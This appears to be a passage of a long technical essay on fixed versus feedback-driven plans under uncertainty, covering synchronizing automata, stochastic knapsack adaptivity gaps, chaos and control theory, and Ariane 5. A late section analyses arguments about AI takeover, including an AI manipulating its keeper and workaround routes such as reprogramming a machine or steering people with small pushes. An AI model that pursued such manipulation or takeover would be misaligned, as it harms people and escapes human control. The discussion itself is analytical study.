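Action *a* removes no uncertainty, because it never sends two different states to the same state. Action *b* merges states 3 and 0, and three *a*'s then move the remaining possible states so that the next *b* can merge two more of them.

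Working without sensors takes more actions. Someone who could see the state would apply *a* until the automaton reached 0, which takes at most three actions and one and a half on average. The fixed plan always takes nine. For the *n*-state version of Černý's automaton, the shortest reset word has (*n* − 1)² actions, according to Volkov's (2025) survey, *List of Results on the Černý Conjecture and Reset Thresholds*. Someone who could see the state would need at most *n* − 1. With 100 states, the fixed plan takes 9,801 actions, compared with at most 99 for someone who can see.

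According to the Černý conjecture, if an automaton with *n* states has a reset word, it has one no longer than (*n* − 1)². *Synchronizing Automata* (2026), a survey of open problems, still lists the conjecture as unproved. The proved limits are much higher. For over thirty years, the best was (*n*³ − *n*)/6, or 166,650 actions for 100 states, according to *Slowly synchronizing automata with fixed alphabet size* (2016).

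Most automata are far easier to reset. *Short Synchronizing Words for Random Automata* proves that a randomly chosen automaton with *n* states very probably has a reset word no longer than about √*n* times a logarithmic factor. This is plausible because a random action sends many states to the same place. Applying one for the first time in a large automaton typically leaves only about 63% of the states possible, whereas *b* in Černý's automaton merges only one pair at a time. So a blind plan can be short even for a very large system, if the system's actions merge many states at once.

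### How hard such plans are to find

In AI research, a conformant plan is one that works from every possible starting state without sensing. Reset words are conformant plans, and *Certified Grasping* (2019) describes Goldberg's squeezes as a particular case of the same idea. In classical planning, the planner knows the starting state and exactly what each action will do. Contingent planning allows rules like the thermostat's, which choose an action based on a sensor reading.

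Finding a conformant plan can take much more computing than finding a classical one, because the planner has to keep track of a set of possible states instead of a single state. A problem described by ten yes-or-no facts has 1,024 states. It has 2¹⁰²⁴ sets of states, a number with 309 digits. Complexity theorists compare the kinds of planning by how the computing they require grows with the number of facts:

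| Kind of planning | What the actor can see | Complexity | Computing that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | No need to look | PSPACE-complete | Polynomial memory |
| Contingent | The whole state | EXPTIME-complete | Exponential time |
| Conformant | Nothing | EXPSPACE-complete | Exponential memory |
| Contingent | Part of the state | 2-EXPTIME-complete | Doubly exponential time |

Planning is easiest when the whole state is visible, because the planner needs only one response for each state, and harder when nothing is visible. It is hardest when only part of the state is visible, because the planner has to track sets of possible states and also prepare for every observation.

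Many problems are easier than these worst cases, but even small contingent plans can be slow to compute. In *Multi-tier Automated Planning for Adaptive Behavior*, Ciolek, D'Ippolito and colleagues (2020) planned for a robot that had to walk two cells along a corridor and might get scratched or fail to move. Their plan included less ambitious goals to adopt if the robot's assumptions were wrong. An existing planning program took about 600 seconds to produce a controller with 29 states.

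Conformant planning is easier when the planner can list every state individually. A reset word exists only if every pair of states can be merged, which the planner can check pair by pair. If so, it can build the sequence by merging one pair after another until a single state remains. Goldberg cites a proof that finding the *shortest* such sequence is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast on every large case. A superior planner could therefore find shorter blind plans and solve problems too large for people, but it could not find a conformant plan where none exists.

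### Plans that tolerate failed actions

The nine-action word works without any knowledge of the starting state, but if any one of its actions fails, at least one start leads to the wrong state. For example, if the last *b* has no effect, the automaton ends in state 3 from three of the four starts.

A *k*-fault-tolerant plan is one that reaches the goal even if up to *k* operations fail. As Ciolek and colleagues recount, Carmel Domshlak studied these in 2013 as *k*-admissible plans and showed how to find them with methods from classical planning. Such a plan can be contingent, or it can be fixed, with spare actions built in. For Černý's automaton, the sixteen-action word *b aaa b a b aa b a b aaa b* takes every starting state to state 0 even if any one action has no effect, and no one has to detect whether an action failed or which one it was.

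Suppose each action has an independent 5% chance of doing nothing. The nine-action word is sure to work only if every action succeeds, which happens 63% of the time. The sixteen-action word is sure to work if at most one action fails, which happens 81% of the time, so the seven extra actions roughly halve the risk. Someone who could see the state would do better with fewer actions by applying *a* until the automaton reached 0, however many times *a* failed.

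The number *k* has to be finite, since no plan reaches the goal if every action fails. The planner must also know what effect a failure can have. The sixteen-action word allows for an action that does nothing, but not for one that breaks the machine. Ciolek and colleagues' corridor robot could also run, which would be quicker but might leave it unusable. Their plan never uses running, because no later action could repair the damage.

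### Where blind plans stop working

A blind plan depends on the planner knowing what its actions do. *Interactive Perception* (2016), a survey of robotics research, notes that sensorless manipulation needs a model of how actions narrow the possibilities, and that a good enough model of a complex system may not be available. A small error in the model can ruin the plan. If action *b* in Černý's automaton really sends state 3 to 1 instead of 0, the nine-action word ends in state 0 from two starts and in state 1 from the other two, but the planner would believe it had succeeded every time.

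The planner also needs a complete list of possible states. Goldberg could cover every angle because he assumed that parts would lie flat and arrive one at a time. His list does not include a part that arrives upside down, or two parts stuck together. It also leaves out changes that the robot doesn't cause. Lima, Cashmore and colleagues note in *Robust Plan Execution with Unexpected Observations* (2020) that planners usually assume the world changes only when the robot acts, although real surroundings often change by themselves. If somebody turns the part after the last squeeze, the robot will pass it on at the wrong angle.

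Finally, some actions must merge different states into one. An action that can always be exactly reversed never does this, because it keeps different states different. Merging actions are common where there are walls and friction, but they also exist elsewhere. For example, resetting a password leaves an account in a known state whatever the old password was. But an opponent can separate the states again by changing the password, and in some physical systems, such as a pole balanced on its end, similar states diverge on their own.

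Many practical tasks meet these conditions only some of the time. In *Robust Physics-Based Manipulation by Interleaving Open and Closed-Loop Execution*, Agboh and Dogar (2021) tasked a robot arm with reaching for an object on a crowded shelf without knocking anything off. They say that completely robust fixed plans tend to be conservative, and that for many such tasks they are extremely hard to find or may not exist. So they used fixed plans for the parts of the task that allowed it, and feedback for the rest.

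To separate these parts, they measured whether uncertainty shrank or grew. Their program simulated each movement from several slightly different starting positions and calculated

*E* = average spread of positions after the movement / average spread before it

If *E* is below 1, the possible outcomes are converging. The ratios multiply over successive movements, so a movement that halves the spread makes up for a later one that increases it by half. The program repeated the test in simulations where the objects had different weights, sizes and friction, and kept the worst result. The robot carried out the stretches with *E* below 1 without using its cameras, but for the others it used them and replanned after every step.

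Agboh and Dogar compared five methods on the same 20 arrangements of objects, for 100 runs in all. On average, their mixed method carried out 38% of its actions without feedback. It succeeded about 35% more often than an ordinary fixed plan, and about as often as a method that used feedback throughout, while taking 40% less time to execute. Among the methods that used no feedback, planning for errors in the physical model gave about 10% more successes than planning only for errors in the starting positions, although with 20 arrangements that is at most two more successes.

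The mixed method took longer to plan before the robot moved, but Agboh and Dogar estimate that using 64 processor cores instead of four would remove most of that delay. More computing power would not make every movement safe to carry out without sensing. In one of their examples, a single push makes a cylinder's position more certain but a box's position less certain, because the gripper sometimes catches and turns the box and sometimes misses it.

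## Packing a knapsack with items of unknown size: what a fixed plan gives up

A conformant plan removes uncertainty altogether, but a fixed plan that leaves uncertainty in place may still be good enough if adapting to results along the way would do only a little better. Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008), in *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, worked out how much adapting helps when someone packs a knapsack one item at a time. The packer knows each item's value but, until inserting it, knows only the probabilities of its possible sizes. Items can't be taken out again. The first item that doesn't fit ends the packing and earns nothing, while the items already inside keep their value. The same mathematics describes a machine that has to finish as much valuable work as possible before a deadline, when nobody knows how long a job will take until it is done.

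In this problem, a fixed plan is an order in which to insert the items. In a contingent plan, which computer scientists call an adaptive policy, the choice of each item depends on how much room is left.

Suppose the knapsack has a capacity of 10 and there are three items. Item A is worth 1 and has size 2 or 8 with equal chance. Item B is worth 1 and has size 8. Item C is worth 0.5 and has size 2.

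| Plan | Value if A has size 2 | Value if A has size 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B in either order, then C | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Any order with C first or second | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A first, then B if it fits, otherwise C | 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 |

Each of the six possible orders earns 1.5 on average, so thinking harder about the order gains nothing. Someone who inserts A and sees its size before choosing the next item earns 1.75 on average, the most they could earn even if they had known A's size from the start.

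The ratio here is 1.75/1.5, or about 1.17. Dean and colleagues define the adaptivity gap of a problem as the largest value this ratio can approach over all possible sets of items:

adaptivity gap = sup (average value of the best adaptive policy / average value of the best fixed plan)

This definition compares the best possible plans, whether or not anybody can find them. A superior planner may get closer to the best fixed plan, but it can't make that plan better.

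A short rule can sometimes replace an enormous list of instructions. In one of Dean and colleagues' examples, with forty items of two kinds, the best policy's full decision tree has more than 100 billion endings. The packer can follow this policy by inserting an item of one kind when the remaining room is an odd number and an item of the other kind when it is even.

### Why a fixed order earns at least a quarter

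For the knapsack, Dean and colleagues proved that the gap is at most 4, improving their 2004 bound of 7. They first bound the value an adaptive policy can achieve, then construct a fixed order that achieves at least a quarter of that bound.

Sizes are scaled so that the knapsack's capacity is 1. Let μᵢ be the average size of item *i*, counting any size above 1 as 1, and let wᵢ be the item's value multiplied by the chance that it fits into an empty knapsack.

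An adaptive policy has to choose each item before learning its size, so over many packings, the total actual size of the items it tries averages out to their total expected size. The items that fit have a total size of at most 1, the knapsack's capacity, and the one that overflows counts for at most 1 more. Even the best policy therefore tries, on average, items with a total expected size of no more than 2. This average can come as close to 2 as one likes. If each item fills the whole knapsack 1% of the time and otherwise takes no room, a policy with an unlimited supply will try 200 items on average until one overflows, and 200 × 0.01 = 2.

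A policy therefore can't earn more than someone who fills two knapsacks with the items that offer the most value for their average size. Dean and colleagues sharpened this limit. Number the items so that wᵢ/μᵢ decreases, and let

M = w₁ + w₂(1 − μ₁) + w₃(1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂) + …

They proved that no adaptive policy earns more than 2M on average.

If any item has a wᵢ of at least M/2, the fixed plan is to insert only that item. Otherwise, the packer inserts items in the formula's order until one overflows. Counting each item at wᵢ, the items they try, including any that overflows, are worth at least M on average. At most one item can overflow, and it is worth less than M/2, so the packer keeps at least M/2 on average, which is a quarter of 2M.

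In the example with A, B and C, M is 1.7, so the proof shows that no policy earns more than 3.4 and that some fixed order earns at least 0.85. The best policy actually earns 1.75 and the best fixed order earns 1.5, which are much closer together. The worst-case ratio may also be far below 4. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, raised the largest demonstrated ratio from 1.25 to about 1.37, so the true worst case lies between about 1.37 and 4.

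Barak and Talgam-Cohen mainly study a harsher version, in which an overflow destroys the value of everything in the knapsack. They compare it to a drone that collects samples and loses them all if its battery runs out. Watching is worth more here because the packer also learns when to stop, and the gap is between 2 and 8.47. One well-timed look at the knapsack can multiply the average value by up to 1.69. More looks help further, and a constant number, however many items there are, is enough to get within a factor of about 6.44 of the value from looking after every item. Needing only a few looks is useful when each one takes time or money.

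Both versions assume that the packer can't undo an insertion, and Dean and colleagues use an example to show how much this matters. There are 100 items, each worth 1 and equally likely to take no room or to be slightly too big for the empty knapsack. On average, the packer fits about one item before an oversized one ends the process. If the packer could throw out oversized items and continue, the average would be 50. The items are identical beforehand, so their order makes no difference, and the whole improvement comes from being able to continue after a failure.

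### When one result decides the next step

In other problems, the advantage of adapting has no limit like the knapsack's factor of 4. Suppose an actor may open only one of ten doors and learns which is the right one after the plan has started. A fixed plan succeeds 10% of the time, but an adaptive one always succeeds. With a thousand doors, the adaptive plan succeeds a thousand times as often as the fixed one.

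In the knapsack problem, A's size changes how much room is left but carries no information about the other items. The clue determines which door to open, and opening any other door fails completely. The gap is large only when an early result changes which later action is right and the wrong action is much worse. Otherwise, an actor who ignores the result loses little or nothing.

A puzzle about coins shows how small the loss can be. A player has one coin that always lands tails and one fair coin, and wants to see both a head and a tail in as few flips as possible. The best fixed order takes three flips on average. An adaptive player flips the fair coin first. If it lands heads, they flip the other coin and finish in two. If it lands tails, they keep flipping the fair coin until it lands heads, which brings the total to three on average. The adaptive average is therefore 2.5, and the gap,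 measured as the ratio of the two averages, is 1.2. The gap is small because using the wrong coin after the first flip wastes only one flip. *An Exact Algorithm for the Unanimous Vote Problem* (2025) found a gap of about 1.2 for puzzles of this kind with any number of coins, each flipped at most once. *On Extensions of the Unanimous Vote Problem* (2026) proves that the gap is exactly 1.2 when the player can flip each coin as often as they like, so no set of coins has a larger gap than this pair.

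Covering problems, where someone must get everything on a list as cheaply as possible, can resemble the doors. Suppose a workshop needs ten different parts. A mixed box contains nine of them, with each part equally likely to be missing, and every part is also sold singly at the same price as the box. Someone who buys the box and checks which part is missing can complete the set with one more purchase, for a total of two. Someone who must fix the order of purchases in advance, and stops when the set is complete, needs 6.5 purchases on average. With a hundred parts and a box containing ninety-nine, the first buyer still needs two purchases, while the second needs 51.5 on average.

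Mathematicians already knew that the gap could grow in proportion to *d* for a list of *d* objects. *The Power of Adaptivity for Stochastic Submodular Cover* (2021) shows that it grows no faster than about *d* log *d*, improving on the previous upper bound of *d*².

The workshop can do much better without looking if the shop sells several mixed boxes, packed independently. Nine times out of ten, a second box contains the part missing from the first, so buying boxes until the set is complete takes only 2.11 purchases on average, and this redundancy provides nearly all the benefit of looking. More generally, allowing an actor to use the same item repeatedly reduces the worst gap for covering problems from at least the order of *d* to the order of log *d*.

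Computer scientists have also studied searches, under the name of stochastic probing. The searcher knows how likely each element is to be valuable, but has to probe an element to find out whether it is, and can probe only some of them. Gupta, Nagarajan and Singla (2016), in *Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Probing*, showed that when the finds have diminishing returns, the adaptivity gap stays below a constant however many elements there are. They point out that a planner can then concentrate on fixed plans, which are easier to find and to write down.

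In a simple case, a prospector can dig three times across two valleys. Each dig has a 50% chance of finding gold, but only the first find in each valley counts. The best fixed plan digs twice in one valley and once in the other, for an average of 1.25 finds. An adaptive prospector leaves a valley as soon as it has produced gold and averages 1.375 finds, which is 10% more. The fixed plan sometimes wastes a dig in a valley that has already produced gold, but the other digs keep their value.

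In the worst case for searches like this one, the gap is e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh proved this for a family of limits that includes a fixed number of probes, according to *Submodular Dominance and Applications* (2022). *(Near) Optimal Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Multi-Value Probing* (2019) proves that if the searcher must also follow one of a set of permitted routes, the gap can approach 2 but never exceed it.

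The gap has no such ceiling when early choices determine which later finds the searcher can keep. For example, a path might divide into ten branches at each of a hundred junctions, with each branch having an independent 10% chance of holding a coin. The searcher can inspect all ten branches at each junction they reach, but can keep only coins that lie along a single route. If they choose the route in advance, they will collect about ten coins, and perhaps one more by turning off near the end. If they choose as they go, they will find a coin at about 65% of the junctions and collect about 65 coins. With a hundred branches at each junction and a 1% chance of a coin on each, choosing as they go yields about sixty times as many coins on a long enough path.

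In *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First*, Rubinstein and Singla (2026) built their hardest cases from branching paths like these. They showed that when the limits on which of *n* elements the searcher may probe and keep can be arbitrary, the worst gap grows roughly as the square of log *n*, so squaring the number of elements only quadruples the gap. They report that Li, Lu and Zhang proved in 2025 that the gap grows roughly as log *n* when each element is worth either 0 or 1. The larger gap arises when some elements are worth much more than others, and the adaptive searcher probes the most valuable ones first, then fits the smaller choices around the results. Rubinstein and Singla recommend settling high-stakes decisions early as a general principle under uncertainty.

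### Known probabilities and no opponent

These theorems compare planners who know the odds. Dean and colleagues assume that the packer knows the probability of every possible size and that the sizes are independent. *Supermodular Approximation of Norms and Applications* (2024) makes the same assumptions for probing.

If the packer is wrong about the odds, the adaptive policy can do worse than a fixed order. Suppose A in the first example actually has size 9, which the packer thought impossible. Someone who inserts A first sees the problem immediately, but neither B nor C now fits, so they earn 1 instead of the 1.75 they expected. Someone who inserts B and then C earns 1.5 whatever A's size, because those two items fill the knapsack exactly. A packer who doubted their estimate of A might sensibly give up the extra 0.25 and leave A until last. Dean and colleagues' fixed order requires only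 each item's average size and its chance of fitting into an empty knapsack, whereas the best adaptive policy generally depends on the full set of probabilities.

The knapsack theorem also concerns average value, which matters less to an actor with a single goal. If the packer needs a total of 2, the best fixed order and the best adaptive policy both succeed half the time. If the packer needs only 1.5, both methods can always succeed. Watching raises the average value but doesn't improve the chance of reaching either target. In the ten-door problem, where only complete success counts, watching raises the chance of success from 10% to 100%.

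None of these problems includes an opponent. The actor's choices don't change the sizes or the coins, so watching can't hurt an actor who has the right odds. If a rival saw A go in and took C away, the adaptive packer's average would fall from 1.75 to 1.5, the same average the packer could have achieved without looking.

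## Pinball and the balanced pole: where no fixed plan works

In the knapsack problem, a good fixed plan achieves at least a quarter of the value of the best adaptive policy. There is no such guarantee in systems where small errors grow, because a plan that starts out almost right can soon be completely wrong.

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) used such systems to argue that even a superintelligence would be bad at some things. They assumed it would have unlimited computing power and memory but would have to obey the laws of physics. Their main examples are chaotic systems, such as the weather, in which uncertainty grows exponentially with time. Forecasters can simulate the weather well for a few days, but after about ten days their simulations do worse than a guess based on the local climate.

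### Twelve bounces

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) worked out the limit for a simplified pinball table. Three disks of radius *R* = 2 cm stand in a triangle, with gaps of *L* = 5 cm between them. There is no friction, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Imagine two balls approaching a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart. They hit the curved edge at slightly different points, where the surface faces in directions that differ by at least *d*/*R*. Bouncing doubles this difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R* to each other. When they reach the next disk, they are at least 2*Ld*/*R* apart. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least

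2*L*/*R* = (2 × 5)/2 = 5

An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, in a ball's position grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should hit the next disk in the centre misses it.

More intelligence doesn't raise this limit, because the rules of the game are already simple. Anyone who knew the exact starting position could trace the ball's path with a ruler and compasses. Better instruments help, but predicting each extra bounce requires five times more precision. A player who places the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine bounces. Beyond that, Heninger argues, quantum mechanics limits prediction, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

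### An error that doubles

A single equation describes the simplest system of this kind:

xₙ₊₁ = a·xₙ + zₙ − uₙ

Here *x* is the object's distance from where the actor wants it, *u* is the actor's push, *z* is a random disturbance, and *a* is the factor by which each step multiplies an error. If *a* is 2, an error of 1 mm grows to about a metre in ten steps. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more accurately delays this by only about ten steps, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Heninger and Johnson suspect that weather forecasting shows the same pattern. Forecasts have improved at a steady rate, and they guess that this took exponentially more computing power.

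A cleverer choice of pushes doesn't help either. Suppose the actor can't tell whether the starting position is *x* or *x*′. A fixed plan makes the same pushes in both cases, so for the same disturbances they cancel out of the difference:

xₙ₊₁ − x′ₙ₊₁ = a(xₙ − x′ₙ)

The planner can shift the whole range of possible positions but can't narrow it, so a superintelligence's fixed plan leaves exactly as much uncertainty as one chosen at random.

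A pole balanced on its end behaves this way while its tilt is small. For a light, metre-long pole with a weight on top, the tilt doubles about every 0.22 seconds, so making the initial tilt a thousand times smaller keeps the pole up for only about two more seconds. People can balance a broom on one hand for much longer because they watch it and move their hand.

### How much feedback is enough

Control theorists have calculated how much feedback the person with the broom needs. By the data-rate theorem, keeping the error bounded takes more than log₂ *a* bits per step, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Tatikonda and Mitter proved a general version in 2004. *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates* (Nair and Evans, 2005) extended the theorem to systems with random disturbances.

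To see why the theorem holds, suppose the actor knows only that *x* lies within a range of width *W*. One step stretches the range to *aW*. The actor then receives a message with *M* possible values, which can at best narrow the range to one of *M* equal parts. The remaining range has width *aW*/*M*, which is less than *W* only if *M* is greater than *a*. The message carries log₂ *M* bits, so the range shrinks only if this is more than log₂ *a*.

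In *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) found that when every step has the same set of messages, the smallest number of messages that can stabilize the system is the whole-number part of *a*, plus one. If *a* is below 2, two messages are enough, such as "left" and "right". If *a* is exactly 2, the actor needs three.

Suppose *a* is 1.5 and disturbances never exceed 1 mm per step. An actor who learns only which side of the target the object is on can keep it within 4 mm forever. If the object is within a distance *C* of the target, the actor pushes it back by 0.75*C*. The object is then within 0.75*C* + 1 mm of the target. Repeating this brings the limit down to 4 mm.

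A single unexpectedly large disturbance would defeat this rule. Kostina and colleagues therefore use an occasional message to check whether the object is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the actor stops pushing and searches larger and larger ranges until it finds the object, then returns to the normal rule. They also extended their results to messages that arrive after a fixed delay and to cases where a small share of messages is lost.

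Together, these instructions make up a contingent plan. A superior planner might invent a rule like this one, which survives surprises using only one bit per step, but if *a* is above 1, no planner can invent a rule that survives them using none. The theorem also limits an actor who checks only occasionally. If *a* is 2 and the actor looks every tenth step, the actor has to distinguish more than 1,024 positions at each look.

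In systems with several variables, the actor needs feedback only about the directions in which errors grow, and the bits needed for each direction add up. If errors double in one direction, quadruple in another and shrink in all the rest, the actor needs more than three bits per step. These results are for linear systems, where doubling a cause doubles its effect. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that in nonlinear systems, holding the state at one point, keeping it within a region and bringing it back from anywhere are fundamentally different problems. Near a balance point, however, the same formula gives the minimum data rate.

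The actor doesn't need to know *a* precisely. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) gives a strategy that uses only a limited flow of observations to stabilize a system whose growth factor changes unpredictably.

### One bit for one bit

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a bound that also covers nonlinear systems. They measure uncertainty by its entropy, which is counted in bits, so a system that may be in any of eight equally likely states has an entropy of three bits. Their bound is

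ΔH(with looking) ≤ ΔH(without looking) + I

The left side is the uncertainty that an action can remove if the actor looks first. The first term on the right is the most that any action can remove if the actor doesn't look, and *I* is the information gained by looking. Each bit gained by looking therefore lets the actor remove at most one more bit of uncertainty.

Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and the actor can either flip it or leave it alone. If the actor can't see the switch, neither action makes its position more certain. An actor who can see it gains one bit and can ensure it ends up on. A sensor that is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits. If the actor flips the switch whenever the sensor reads "off", the switch ends up on 90% of the time, which removes the same 0.53 bits of uncertainty.

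If the actor also has a button that turns the switch on whatever its position, it doesn't need to look. Goldberg's squeezes work like that button. The bound therefore allows fixed plans to succeed if the available actions reduce uncertainty by themselves. If every action lets uncertainty grow, the term for acting blind is negative, and the actor must gain at least enough information to offset it to keep uncertainty from growing.

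The bound applies to a single action by a controller that doesn't use memory. In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd left memory, learning and adaptation to future work.

### Small corrections to a chaotic system

Sensitivity to small errors also makes a chaotic system respond strongly to small pushes. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke proposed a way of using this in 1990. Touchette and Lloyd illustrate their method with a formula that ecologists use as a simple model of an animal population:

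xₙ₊₁ = r·xₙ(1 − xₙ)

Here *x* is the population as a share of its maximum and *r* is its growth rate. If *r* is 3.9, the population changes chaotically from year to year, although there is one value, about 0.7436, where it would stay if it landed there exactly. Near that value, each year multiplies a deviation by about 1.9 and reverses its direction, so a deviation of 0.001 grows to cover most of the possible range in about ten years.

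To hold the population steady, the controller waits until the population happens to come close to 0.7436 and then adjusts *r*. If the population is 0.001 too high, raising *r* by a quarter of one per cent, from 3.90 to 3.91, for one year reduces the deviation to less than 0.00001.

But if the population is 0.001 too low, the same increase in *r* almost quadruples the deviation, so a controller who can't see the population doesn't know which way to adjust *r*. Touchette and Lloyd showed that if all the permitted adjustments leave the system chaotic, a controller can't hold it in place without measuring it. At each step, the controller needs at least as much information as the uncertainty added under the least chaotic adjustment.

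### Ways around the limit

Heninger's post, *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, drew strong objections on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. One commenter pointed out that a limit on predicting the ball does not limit the player's score. Expert players rarely let the ball bounce around at random. They catch it with the flippers and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. Heninger had described this strategy himself, but had also written that nobody can plan a consistently successful strategy without predicting what will happen. A later reviewer rejected that claim and quoted the writer Gwern, who says that professionals can play for days without losing a ball.

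The critics are right that a superintelligence could be far better than people at pinball, and at much else, without being able to predict a thirteenth bounce. But expert players watch the ball as they play. Their success shows that an actor can avoid most of the chaos, but not that they could play from a list of flipper movements written beforehand.

A planner can also pursue goals that don't depend on unpredictable details. The same commenter suggested that someone worried about hurricanes could change taxes and insurance decades in advance so that fewer people live on the coast. Nobody has to predict a particular storm for this to work. A fixed plan can succeed despite enormous uncertainty if every likely outcome is good enough. Heninger and Johnson agree that the averages of a chaotic system are often predictable, but warn that in some systems the averages also change unpredictably.

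Fast reactions can make up for poor predictions. The commenter's example is a fusion reactor, where simple but very fast controllers hold a chaotic plasma in place. The metre-long pole shows why this works. If someone looks at the pole once a second, its tilt can grow 23-fold between looks, so they need fairly precise measurements. At a hundred looks a second, the tilt grows by only 3% each time, and they only need to know whether the pole is leaning left or right. Both observers need at least 4.5 bits of information per second, but the faster one can correct each error while it is still small. Long delays let errors grow before they can be corrected, which is one reason why spacecraft landing on other planets steer themselves.

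Unlike these examples, another of the commenter's examples, the Kapitza pendulum, removes the need for feedback in an unstable system. A motor shakes the pivot rapidly up and down, which keeps the pendulum balanced upside down without any sensor. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a reply to the argument from chaos, makes the same point about a double pendulum, which can move chaotically.

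The shaking is a fixed plan, and it works because it makes the upright position stable. In the equation for *x*, a push has the same effect wherever the object is, but the effect of shaking depends on the pendulum's tilt. On average, shaking pushes a tilted pendulum back towards upright. With some friction, pendulums that start at different tilts then end up in the same position, much as objects in Erdmann and Mason's tray end up in the same corner.

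This takes considerable force. *Interfacial fluid instabilities and Kapitsa pendula* (2015) notes that the movements are very small but their acceleration can be much greater than gravity. For a 10 cm pendulum whose pivot moves 5 mm to either side of its middle position, the motor must shake the pivot at least 45 times a second, with a peak acceleration about 40 times gravity. *Energy cost of dynamical stabilization* (Allahverdyan and Khalafyan, 2022) studied a version that runs on stored energy and found that a pendulum able to recover from one disturbance may not survive several.

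A planner might also find a way around the unpredictability. The LessWrong commenter lists ways to get a high pinball score that involve no skill with the ball, such as steering it with magnets, reprogramming the machine or sticking false numbers over the display. This is a strong reply, because the argument from chaos rules out a takeover only if it applies to every route. A planner who is good at finding alternatives will often find one where errors shrink or don't matter.

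### Societies and opponents

*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) applies these ideas to stories of AI takeover. In one story, an AI says something to its keeper that slightly changes the tone in which the keeper speaks to the next person, starting a chain of events that ends with deadly microscopic factories. AI Impacts calls the story ridiculous because some link in the chain would depend on something chaotic. The AI speaks once and makes no later corrections, so it would need the kind of prediction that the pinball calculation rules out. AI Impacts adds that few people's worries about AI depend on such a story.

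There is much less evidence for whole societies. AI Impacts thinks markets are probably chaotic to some extent and traffic may be, but says this is hard to prove for systems with so many parts. It gives no growth factor for either, so nobody can use its argument to calculate how long a political or military plan would stay on course. City planners also try to keep traffic out of chaotic conditions. Timetables, contracts and laws have a similar effect when they bring people back to the same behaviour after small disturbances, and a fixed plan could take advantage of that.

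AI Impacts also discusses research by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who argue that intelligence helps less with long-term goals than with short-term ones. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists scored higher on cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts suggests that leaders may instead need other qualities, such as charisma. It accepts that chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence, but doubts Barak and Edelman's conclusion that people using narrower AI could compete with a superintelligence.

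The evidence about individual people is better but incomplete. Neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and when they do, prediction errors typically grow substantially within a second. AI Impacts infers from this that an AI couldn't manipulate someone by simulating their brain and testing different sentences on the simulation. It accepts that some human behaviour is predictable and has not checked how successful the best human brainwashers are. It describes its page as "a springboard for discussion, not a list of conclusions".

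In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a commenter replied that people manipulate each other all the time without being superintelligent. A swindler can watch a victim's face and change the story without simulating the victim's neurons. Another commenter thought that if chaos in a person's mind meant an AI had to keep renewing its influence, a nature retreat might be enough to remove the influence.

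In the same discussion, commenters considered whether an AI could steer a chaotic system with tiny pushes. One argued that a precise enough measurement would let an actor with even slight influence control the system far into the future. Others replied that this requires continuing intervention, and that the system will drift from its intended course if the actor loses contact with it. AI Impacts similarly says that controlling the weather would require new adjustments every day.

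Opponents make steering even harder. One commenter argued that people who observe and react more quickly than the AI could cancel its small pushes with much less intelligence, unless it disabled them first. Opponents could also make some decisions at random. Suppose an opponent tosses a coin in each of ten rounds to choose between two moves, and each known reply works against only one of them. A fixed plan using those replies has one chance in 1,024 of getting all ten right, however intelligent the planner. An actor who sees each move before replying can get them all right, and so can one who can't see the moves but has found a reply that works against both.

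## Ariane 5 and the 27 program versions: backups that fail together

An actor that can't find one action that suits every case can prepare several and hope that one works. Rocket engineers routinely do this. When the European rocket Ariane 5 first flew, on 4 June 1996, it carried two guidance units to measure its orientation and movement. If the main unit failed, the flight computer would switch to the backup. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, both units stopped working, and the rocket swerved, broke up and exploded.

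The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a single calculation. A program in each unit converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which can't hold anything above 32,767. Engineers had written the program for Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, so the number grew too large, the conversion failed, and the unit shut itself down. The backup ran the same program and had shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds earlier, so more identical backups would not have helped. With no working backup to switch to, the flight computer treated the main unit's error report as flight data and swung the nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not happened.

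The designers had found seven variables that might cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to save computing time, reasoning that physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep the values small enough, as they did on Ariane 4. The calculation was for aligning the units on the launch pad and wasn't needed in flight. It ran on for about 40 seconds after lift-off only because this had helped Ariane 4 crews restart an interrupted countdown.

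The Board criticized a habit of planning only for random failures, such as a component wearing out. The specification required a unit that detected an error to shut down and let its identical backup take over, which makes sense if failures are random. But the error was in the design, so both units shut down under this rule, although neither was physically faulty. The rocket had feedback and a contingent plan for a failed unit, and following that plan helped destroy the rocket. The Board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best estimates.

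### Twenty-seven programmers

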